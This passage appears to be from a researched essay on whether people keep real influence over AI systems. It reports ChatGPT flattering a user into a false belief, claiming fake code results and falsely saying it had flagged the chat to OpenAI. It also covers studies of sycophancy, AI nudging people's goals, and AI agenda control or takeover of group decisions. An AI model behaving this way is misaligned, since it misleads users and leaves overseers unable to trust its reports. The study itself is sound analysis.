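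A third test is whether the person would keep her new opinion after learning how she formed it. People who learned about the assistant's bias after writing kept their new opinion, at least for the few minutes until the survey. Perhaps they considered the bias and still found the arguments good, or perhaps they couldn't undo its effect. We can't tell which from the experiment, so we shouldn't treat the lasting shift as a sign that they approved of it.

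These tests make steering a matter of degree, and the same sentence can both inform and steer. The distinction still matters for influence, because informing someone makes her request depend more on the facts, which is usually what she wants, while steering her makes it depend more on how somebody configured the system. With a far more capable system, she would struggle to tell which was happening, because she couldn't check what it would have said if the facts had been different, or which good arguments it left out.

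### Serving people's intentions while changing them

The researchers in these experiments chose the bias. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that something similar would happen with a truthful system that aimed only to give people what they want. By agency they mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in future and being able to achieve them, which is broader than influence over one outcome.

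The argument starts from a system that picks whichever action it expects people to approve of, given their goals. When such systems are widespread, their actions also affect people's goals. Simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy, so a system that aims at approval does better if people come to want simpler things. People wouldn't object, because their sense of agency depends on whether events match their intentions, not on where those intentions came from. We might not notice somebody else changing our goals the way we would notice them moving our arm. The argument doesn't assume that the system seeks power or deceives anyone.

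Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random events keep pushing the value she places on each option up or down, and she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add a system that recommends the option it expects her to value most, and each recommendation raises that option's value to her by 1/200 the size of a random push. She ends up choosing one option almost every time. Her total reward also rises, since that option has become more valuable to her.

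Such small nudges can matter because they keep going in the same direction. Ten thousand nudges in one direction add up to 50, while ten thousand random ones mostly cancel out and typically leave a value no more than about 100 nudges from where it started. Each nudge in the same direction also makes the system more likely to recommend the same option again.

However, the simulation assumes the most disputable part of the argument, that recommendations change what people value. The writing experiments give this some support. Neither the experiments nor the simulation show that a system would discover for itself that it benefits from simplifying people's goals, and in the simulation the researchers built the nudge in. Mitelut and colleagues call it "provably likely" that superhuman systems will find ways to change human choices, which is a much stronger claim than anything they prove. It is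 also unclear whether the simulated person has lost agency. Someone who always orders the same lunch can still order another one, and whether she has lost something depends on how she came to prefer her usual lunch.

Another reply is that a system that served people's intentions would leave their goals alone, because most people intend to keep making up their own minds. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this and answer that developers must make protecting agency a separate objective, with a penalty for every worthwhile goal a person loses. Much of this disagreement is about what "intent" means. Their worry is reasonable if it means whatever people approve of at the time. But if it includes how people would, on reflection, want their own goals to change, a system that quietly simplified those goals would not be serving their intent.

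They accept several practical objections, including that nobody could calculate how each action affects everyone's future options. They suggest starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another objection is that basic needs such as food and company are hard to change. They reply that people could keep these needs, and the feeling of control, while losing most of their actual control.

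They also want AI systems to increasingly replace people in judging whether humans are losing agency, because people cannot foresee the effects of a superhuman system's actions. That may be unavoidable, but a person who wanted to know whether her goals were still her own would then have to rely on the system's judgment.

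## A ChatGPT user convinced he had made a mathematical discovery

For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, relied on ChatGPT to judge his own work. He came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the work was real. ChatGPT said it was each time.

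Hill and Freedman (2025) reported the case for the New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, which DT Next republished. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*, and the New York Times is suing it over copyright, so neither is neutral. But Brooks gave the reporters his entire conversation history, which contains the central facts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later did his own analysis of the full conversation.

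### Three weeks in May

The conversation began on 6 May, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about its digits. It then moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that existing ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where ChatGPT's replies turned from fairly accurate to flattering.

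By midnight, eight hours after the first question, ChatGPT had called a vague idea Brooks had about numbers and time "revolutionary". Brooks was sceptical. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he asked how someone who hadn't graduated from high school could be making mathematical discoveries, and whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

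The conversation lasted about 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. When he wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption, then claimed they had succeeded even though they had made little headway. It told him to warn people, so he wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious. One would also expect silence if the findings were worthless, but ChatGPT presented it as evidence for them.

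Still puzzled by the silence, Brooks asked ChatGPT again whether the whole thing could be a hallucination. It insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it conceded that the work was not sound.

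Brooks had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes the role of cannabis, and his therapist told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. His case isn't unique. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI describes a similar pattern, in which someone presents a grandiose or paranoid idea and the model affirms it and helps build on it.

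Brooks had plenty of influence over the conversation. The framework grew out of his remarks, and it would not have existed if he had asked for recipes that afternoon, as he often did. But he had no influence over the things the conversation described. Nothing he typed changed how secure the world's encryption was, and his warnings could not avert a danger that didn't exist. Because a chatbot's replies change with every message, people constantly see accurate evidence that they influence what it says, and they can easily mistake this for evidence that they influence the things it describes.

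### Why fifty reassurances were worth so little

Fifty reassurances from ChatGPT would not have been enough to make it likely that Brooks had made a real discovery, even if each answer had been independent evidence. Suppose that ChatGPT would always have reassured someone with a real discovery, and that each time someone with a worthless theory asked, it had a 10% chance of telling them the theory was worthless. Someone with a worthless theory would then be reassured all fifty times only 0.5% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of about 190 in favour of a real discovery. If the chance that a recruiter with no training had found a way to break modern encryption was one in a million to begin with, it would have risen to about 1 in 5,000.

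The answers were far from independent. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, which Toner compares to improvisational actors adding to a scene. After a few days of talk about a revolution in mathematics, a reply that called it nonsense would have been badly out of place. If a worthless theory was almost certain to get reassurance in that conversation, the likelihood ratio was close to 1 from the first question to the fiftieth.

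Hill and Freedman tested this by giving excerpts from the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asking each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they picked up the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. So Gemini probably helped Brooks more because it received the whole story in one opening message than because a different company had made it. A new ChatGPT chat might not have had the same effect, because a feature OpenAI released that February let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

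Gemini did not check the mathematics either. It had only Brooks's description, which might have sounded just as implausible if he had really made such a discovery with a chatbot's help. Gemini was right because claims like his are almost always false. Its verdict was useful because it reminded him how unlikely such a discovery was to begin with, which three weeks of praise had obscured, but it could not have distinguished a true claim from a false one. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician whom the reporters consulted, gave a more specific reason for doubt, saying that the work blurred precise technical terms with informal uses of the same words. He also warned that language models often cheat when asked for code to verify something.

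ChatGPT's final admission is weak evidence too. It came after Brooks had changed his own mind, and a system that tends to agree with its user would have backed down then even if the mathematics had been sound. Brooks seems to have had a lot of influence over ChatGPT's verdict on his work. He needed to have none, because the verdict was informative only to the extent that it depended on the work and not on what he hoped to hear.

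Brooks had fewer ways to notice this than it may seem in hindsight. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT gave him what looked like test results. Most of the outsiders he asked didn't answer, and a friend of 20 years told him he might be onto something. A line at the bottom of every conversation warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it didn't identify which statements were wrong, and ChatGPT kept insisting that what it told Brooks was correct.

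### A complaint that went nowhere

After Brooks stopped believing he had made a discovery, ChatGPT told him it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. It repeatedly claimed to have submitted "multiple critical flags" and said the conversation was now marked for human review as a serious incident. Nolan reports that Adler found none of this was true. ChatGPT had no way to alert anyone at OpenAI.

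ChatGPT claimed that Brooks's complaints in the chat had set off a review, which would mean that he had changed what OpenAI did. As far as anyone knows, the complaints changed only the text on his screen. ChatGPT made this claim after admitting that the discovery was false, so the admission did not mean that it had started telling the truth.

Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood as he read that ChatGPT did not have this ability. Even so, the claims were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added it since he left, and he contacted the company. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Even with his general knowledge of how such systems work, he needed someone with access to this one to settle the question.

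Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. According to Adler, their replies were largely generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalization settings, although one eventually acknowledged a "critical failure" in the company's safeguards. Adler also found that OpenAI had automatic classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but had not connected them to anything that would act on the result. OpenAI has since announced changes to help ChatGPT detect signs of distress. Brooks may have contributed to those changes, but nobody has shown that he did. A comment he posted on Reddit had a much clearer effect, because Hill and Freedman say it led them to contact him.

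### How common the flattery is

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and praise them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured it in 11 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

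The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over three sets of messages. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, which would make it about 87%. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

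The Reddit figure implies that a typical model's approval is weak evidence that someone behaved well. Even if the models sided with everyone who was in the right, approval would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2 (100/51). Someone who thought there was an even chance that she had behaved well should be no more than 66% sure of it after a chatbot agreed with her. Disapproval would be much stronger evidence, if models rarely disapprove of people who are in the right.

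People don't seem to discount approval in this way. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up about one point surer than the others, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and were less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

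In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply shifted their view of who was right by about as much either way. Similarly, warning people about the biased writing assistants made no noticeable difference.

### How often conversations go badly wrong

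*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often ordinary users get into trouble. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations with consumers from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, lead them to judgments that don't reflect their values, or lead them to act against their values. Anthropic reports severe cases in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder cases of each occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

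These rates measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. A conversation counts as severe for beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, whether or not the person goes on to believe it. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as people saying they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, since people who come to regret something often don't return to the chat to say so.

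The rates could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, about two thirds of the cases it found would be errors. In validation tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that doesn't rule out errors this rare. Sharma and colleagues say that the figures are not precise estimates.

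Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and rarely by outright fabrication. Users typically sought validation and built on it, and rarely tested whether their beliefs were true. Brooks asked for more than fifty reality checks, so he was more careful than most people in his position.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified people who had acted against their values. The signs often included regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely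 to rate it well. But it also makes sense that people would be satisfied with a conversation that gave them a false belief, since they think they have learned something.

If developers train models on such ratings, they could reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program whose scores for possible replies guide a chatbot's training. Choosing the replies that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest did not much change how common harmful replies were. Such training may therefore preserve the problem without making it worse. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. However, in the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

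### Asking a model what moved it

Brooks mostly asked ChatGPT whether his ideas were good. He could instead have asked what had led it to call them revolutionary. An accurate answer might have been that he seemed excited and that the conversation had been moving toward that conclusion for days. That would have told him more than another assessment of the mathematics.

Nine of the eleven models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom credited suggestions that had changed their answers, so a model's failure to mention a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion had no effect. GPT-5.5 gave no credit to 45% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and 77% of those that hadn't. If a user thought there was a 50% chance that her suggestion had changed the answer, and the model didn't mention it, she should lower her estimate to 37% for GPT-5.5 and 45% for GPT-5 mini. For any of the nine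 models, her estimate would still be at least about 41%, even if the model never credited a suggestion that had made no difference.

Identifying which message changed ChatGPT's answer would be harder in a three-week conversation, where thousands of earlier messages shape each reply and it may be that no single one made the difference. Accurate reports of why ChatGPT answered as it did would also not have prevented its false claims about escalation. Those claims were about what it had done, and a model could accurately describe what influenced its answers while still claiming actions it never took.

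### A more capable witness

ChatGPT was not far more capable than Brooks in the relevant sense, since it failed to break the encryption and Tao could see that something was wrong with the mathematics. But Brooks lacked the expertise to tell when its results were fake, so a system that couldn't do the work looked to him much like one that could do it in ways he couldn't follow.

Repeated questions are a weak check however capable the system is, but other parts of the case may not apply to a more capable one. A better model might keep its judgment through a long conversation, notice that its user had stopped eating, and have no need to fake a result it could produce. OpenAI said that one of its aims for GPT-5, released that August, was to reduce sycophancy.

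Outside opinions could become less useful. Gemini could dismiss Brooks's claim from a description because, in May 2025, a claim like that was almost certainly false. If AI systems make real discoveries more often, such claims will be harder to judge from a description alone, and a doubter will have more need of someone who can follow the work. There may be no one who can follow the work of a far more capable system.

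A more capable system could also report its user's influence more accurately, because it might be better at working out what it would have done if the user had asked for something else. Credit from GPT-5.5 was more informative than credit from GPT-5 mini, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Results from the small models that Zhou and colleagues trained suggest that training may matter more than capability.

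But a system that can identify what changed its answer won't necessarily report it. The same ability would help it predict which account its user would find most believable, and training on people's approval could favour that account over the true one. If a system told the blood-stock manager that her advice had changed the plan, she would need evidence from outside the conversation to judge whether to believe it, such as a record of how often its reports had been right when somebody reran the decision without the advice. Nobody would have to follow the system's reasoning to compile this record, but it would mislead her if the system reported honestly only when it recognised a test.

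## A committee whose options are chosen for it

Brooks could not tell whether his messages affected anything outside the conversation. A committee member can usually tell whether her vote changed the result, because she sees the votes and knows what would have happened if she had voted the other way. But somebody else may still determine the result by deciding which options the committee votes on, or in what order, which political scientists call agenda control. People who keep the final say over a far more capable system's plans will often choose from a list that the system drew up.

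### Three members and three plans

Suppose Amal, Beth and Carl decide how a group of hospitals will ration blood during a shortage, and a system has drawn up plans A, B and C. Amal ranks them A, B, C. Beth ranks them B, C, A, and Carl ranks them C, A, B. They first vote between two of the plans, then between the winner and the third. Each time, everyone votes for the plan he or she prefers.

Amal and Carl prefer A to B, Amal and Beth prefer B to C, and Beth and Carl prefer C to A. Each plan therefore beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

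Whoever sets the order can get any plan she likes by saving it for last. If she wants A, she starts with B against C. B wins and then loses to A. To get B, she starts with A against C, and to get C, she starts with A against B.

Yet every vote goes two to one, so either member of the majority could have reversed it by switching. In the final vote, that member's influence on the outcome is 100 percentage points. Unlike touching a card in the Equivoque, these votes make a difference, so a member who feels influential is right. The person who set the order had just as much influence, because a different order could have changed the result even if the members wanted the same things. A member who checks only whether her vote mattered learns nothing about the effect of the order.

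Members can fight back by looking ahead. When B faces C first and A comes last, Beth can see that B will go on to lose to A, which she likes least. If she votes for C instead, C wins and then beats A, and she gets her second choice. But if the setter expects everyone to look ahead, she can choose a different order and still get any plan she wants:

| First vote | Plan saved for last | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if everyone looks ahead |
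|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

The order of the votes matters only if a majority prefers plan A to plan B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If three people rank three plans at random, a cycle like this happens 1 time in 18. Otherwise one plan beats both of the others and wins in any order.

Choosing which plans go on the list is a more dependable power than choosing the order of the votes. Suppose all three members would have preferred a fourth plan, D, which shares blood with a neighbouring region, but the system leaves it out, so nobody votes on it. A member who has never heard of D can't work out the effect of its omission, although she can work out the effect of the voting order if she sees it.

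If the system considers 1,000 workable plans and lists three, and the committee chooses one, the system has rejected 997 plans and the committee has rejected two. This may help the committee, which could not have read 1,000 plans. If its members would have liked those three best anyway, they have lost nothing. But the vote would look the same to them if the system had left out the hundred plans they would have liked best.

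### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research institute RAND, propose a way to measure how much of a group's decision-making remains with people. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever all its members want, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

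Any two of Amal, Beth and Carl form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three, all of them entirely human. If an AI system takes Carl's seat, only one of the three is still entirely human. If the hospitals instead keep Carl and add two AI members, a majority takes three votes, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, one of them entirely human.

People would still hold three of the five seats, but they would have less influence than their majority suggests if the two AI members are copies of one system and always vote alike. The copies would then need only one human ally to win, while the humans would all have to agree to defeat them. If the humans vote at random on yes-or-no questions, the copies get their way seven times in eight. Each human's vote is decisive a quarter of the time, down from half before the AI members joined, and each human gets their way 62.5% of the time,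 down from 75%. Even this drop would be hard for a human member to notice, because telling the two rates apart with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 210 votes from before the change and 210 from after it.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce people's capacity to shape collective outcomes: people can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can gain one, and AI systems can control the agenda. The first two change who belongs to the coalitions, so a count of coalitions would show them, but it may not show agenda control. When the system draws up the three plans, any two of Amal, Beth and Carl can still carry every vote. An auditor would notice the system's power only if they treated drawing up the plans as part of the decision.

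Moon and Boudreaux want evaluations to cover which alternatives reach people. But in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. An auditor has the same problem and would need an independent way to find out what the system left out.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Whether people have lost influence at that point depends mainly on who is in the coalition. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, but it includes every juror. The danger is presumably a single coalition that includes few people or none.

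Boudreaux told RAND that people might not recover from such a state because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive. These reasons are plausible, but they concern institutions and skills, so the mathematics of coalitions can't establish them. Lost skills and high costs could also cause trouble long before the end state, which supports Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that organisations test in advance whether they could restore human decision-making.

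They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. To apply the model, RAND researchers are working on "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making where people use it. The audits were still in development in June 2026, so it is too early to say how well the measures work on a real committee.

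### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. A low rate could be a warning sign, but people may accept recommendations either because they checked them and agreed or because they know too little to do anything else.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes this difference precise with an economic model of a boss and a subordinate. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the model, the boss (the principal) has the right to choose a project, and the subordinate (the agent) makes proposals. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a disaster for the principal. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*.

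If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because it will probably do her some good and a project she picked blindly might be the disaster. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her knowledge therefore settles a share *E* of the decisions, and the agent's proposal settles

$$(1 - E) \times e.$$

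Suppose the principal is informed 5% of the time and the agent 95% of the time. Then her own knowledge settles 5% of decisions, the agent's proposal settles about 90%, and in the remaining 5% or so nobody proposes anything. She could have stopped any project the agent proposed by refusing it. Like the committee members, she has as much influence as possible over whether a proposed project goes ahead, but almost none over which project is proposed.

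This principal rarely overrides the agent, because she does so only when she is informed and disagrees with him. If their favourites differ half the time, she overrides 2.5% of his proposals. A principal who is always informed, and whose agent shares her favourite 97.5% of the time, also overrides 2.5%. Nobody could distinguish the two by their override rates, even though the first accepts a project she would not have chosen in nearly half of all cases and the second never does.

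Boudreaux puts more weight on trends than on any single figure. But the rate can fall because the system's recommendations have improved or because people have stopped reading them. He also suggests looking at how much time people have to decide, which is a more useful measure. If reviewers once spent ten minutes on each case and now spend twenty seconds, it is hard to believe they still check everything.

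A more direct test is to slip in, say, ten recommendations that are known to be bad. The principal who is always informed would catch all ten, while the one who is informed 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of missing every one. But somebody has to produce bad recommendations that look as good as the real ones, and this gets harder as the system gets better.

A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. The poor judges in Douer and Meyer's experiment got worse results because they relied too much on their own judgement. And someone who never overrides may still have influence. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves a project only if the agent shows her evidence that it isn't harmful. The agent complies, so she never has to refuse, but her right to refuse keeps harmful projects out.

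This works only if the principal can verify the agent's information once she has it. Aghion and Tirole call such information hard. If she can't verify it, they call it soft, and the agent's report is only a suggestion. Much of what a far more capable system tells people would be soft, unless somebody else could check it for them.

The model also suggests that a better agent leaves the principal less informed. The benefit to her of being informed is proportional to

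$$1 - \alpha e,$$

where *α* is the value to her of the agent's favourite project as a share of the value of her own. Say *α* is 90%. If the agent's chance of being informed rises from 50% to 95%, the benefit falls from 0.55 to 0.145, or by about three quarters. She would then reasonably spend less effort on finding things out for herself. This is a sensible use of her time as long as *α* really is 90%, but the less she investigates, the less chance she has of noticing that it has fallen.

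Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for a boss to hold back, since subordinates put in less effort if they expect to be overruled. This may not apply to an AI system, whose effort need not fall when people supervise it closely. If it doesn't, people lose less by staying informed about its work than they would with a human subordinate, although doing so still takes time.

### Uber's human reviewers

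Courts sometimes have to decide whether a human's approval was more than a formality. European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Four drivers invoked this right when Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Its protocols required them to examine other facts as well, and the two had to agree before closing an account. Based on this explanation, the court of first instance accepted that there had been "meaningful human intervention", the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports.

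In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the reviewers affected the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had decided whether to close an account based on a conversation with the driver. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase Turner (2023) also quotes.

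The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough. The interview is reasonable evidence of that involvement, since it gave the reviewers information that the software may not have had, but it doesn't show that anything he said could have saved his account.

The court needed to find only that Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers made a difference, not that they made none. The reviewers may have cleared many drivers whom the software had flagged, and Uber's case would have been helped by a figure showing this. A low figure would have been as ambiguous as any other low override rate. Whether the reviewers felt that they were deciding doesn't seem to have come up, and that feeling would have proved little.

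Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, traces the legal test to European guidelines, under which a review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The required authority is much like Aghion and Tirole's formal authority, and competence is part of what makes authority real. An employer can give a reviewer authority in her contract, but it might not be able to find anyone competent to review the decisions of a far more capable system.

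Metikoš also objects that the ruling limits drivers' right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. He points out that in many situations a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part. Drivers in these situations have a weaker claim to an explanation under the ruling, though they have just as good a reason to want one.

In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, the fine concerns deactivations made with no human involvement, which were temporary for suspected fraud and either temporary or permanent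 for low ratings. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

Drivers may also face a kind of agenda control. They can turn down a ride, but only one that Uber offers them. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, which summarises a claim on behalf of drivers in seven countries, alleges that an automated system decides which driver is offered which ride, without human involvement. These are allegations rather than court findings.

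### Options people have no concepts for

If an Uber driver saw every ride the company could have offered him, he would understand each one. Amal, Beth and Carl would also have understood plan D if the system had shown it to them. The obvious remedy for agenda control is a longer and more honest list, but it only works if people can understand the options.

Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that humans often couldn't tell whether they really influence a superintelligent system, meaning AI whose cognitive abilities exceed ours roughly as ours exceed those of ants. Such a system would probably have options that no human could have imagined and that fit human concepts badly at best. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines people who serve ants and do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts.

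In one of his stories, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. Then a fungus infects the ants, and the humans understand infectious disease but have no way to explain it to them. Many ants die, although nobody has hidden anything from them. In another version, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal because the ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies collapse.

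A rule that people must understand every option would itself control the agenda, since it would exclude whatever they can't understand. It would protect them from some bad plans but also deprive them of some very good ones. They couldn't tell how much they were losing, because they would have to understand the excluded options to judge them.

The best reply is probably that people can choose among goals or summaries and leave the plans to the system. A patient can decide whether another year of life is worth more pain without understanding how a drug works. The ants could not understand an antifungal, but if they can want anything, they can presumably want their colony to survive. Choosing among goals would give people real influence over the outcome.

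But a goal can go wrong in ways the people who set it could never have foreseen. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them there. The ants could not have anticipated this, and the humans couldn't have explained it to them afterwards.

Summaries bring back the problem of the list. If the committee chooses the description "no clinic runs short" and 400 plans fit it, the system still chooses among the 400. This is harmless if the members don't care how the plans differ, but they might care a great deal about differences they have no words for. The system could try to guess what they would want if they understood those differences. Conitzer imagines a committee of humans doing this for the ants, and concludes that its verdict would depend more on the humans' own ideas about what is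 good for ants than on anything the ants want.

Conitzer also considers whether the gap between us and superintelligent AI might be smaller than the comparison with ants suggests. Humans have language and culture, and with enough time and help from AI they might come to understand whatever matters. He finds this possible but sees no reason to be confident. He points out that a century after quantum physics began, people still have little intuitive understanding of it.

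Quantum physics seems to support the reply at least as well as it supports the doubt. Physicists who disagree about what the theory means still use it to make very accurate predictions, and engineers use it to design lasers, because people can see and measure the results. For the same reason, people should be able to choose among goals when the result is something like whether a clinic ran out of blood. Their choice may also affect consequences that no summary mentions, but nobody could aim for those, just as a person cutting a pack of cards affects which card comes up without being able to pick it.

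## Human partners of chess engines

Chess programs, known as engines, have been able to beat the strongest human players since the mid-2000s. People still partner with them, including in tournaments with recorded results, so chess is a good place to look for what a person adds to a much stronger partner.

Garry Kasparov introduced the practice in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. From 2005, freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov's account of one held that year. In his account, teams of people with engines beat the strongest machines, and the winners were two American amateurs who were unusually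 good at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

Also in 2005, the German correspondence player Arno Nickel won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. But three games is a small sample. If half of such games end in draws, a player equal to Hydra would do at least that well about one time in ten.

Correspondence chess players now normally work with engines, which they may use as much as they like during the days or weeks they have for each move.

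### Which human skills predicted results

Krakowski and colleagues followed 112 people who had entered official tournaments with engines up to 2017, and compared their results in three formats. In conventional games, they played without help. In "centaur" games, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine games, a person selected and set up the engine beforehand, and the engine then chose every move.

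The researchers measured chess strength by Elo rating, which is based on past results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. In conventional games, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, a player's own rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning.

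A higher human chess rating did slightly reduce the chance of losing centaur games, by 0.01 percentage points, which Krakowski and colleagues call negligible. However, that seems to be the effect of a single rating point, so 183 points would cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, which is much less than 16 but not negligible. The engine's rating didn't predict results either, presumably because everyone could get a top engine free or cheaply.

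Players whose record in earlier centaur games was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win, and this skill was unrelated to their ordinary chess strength. In engine games, a better record was associated with fewer losses, but that finding rests on only 122 games and was no longer significant in the 74 games with known engine ratings.

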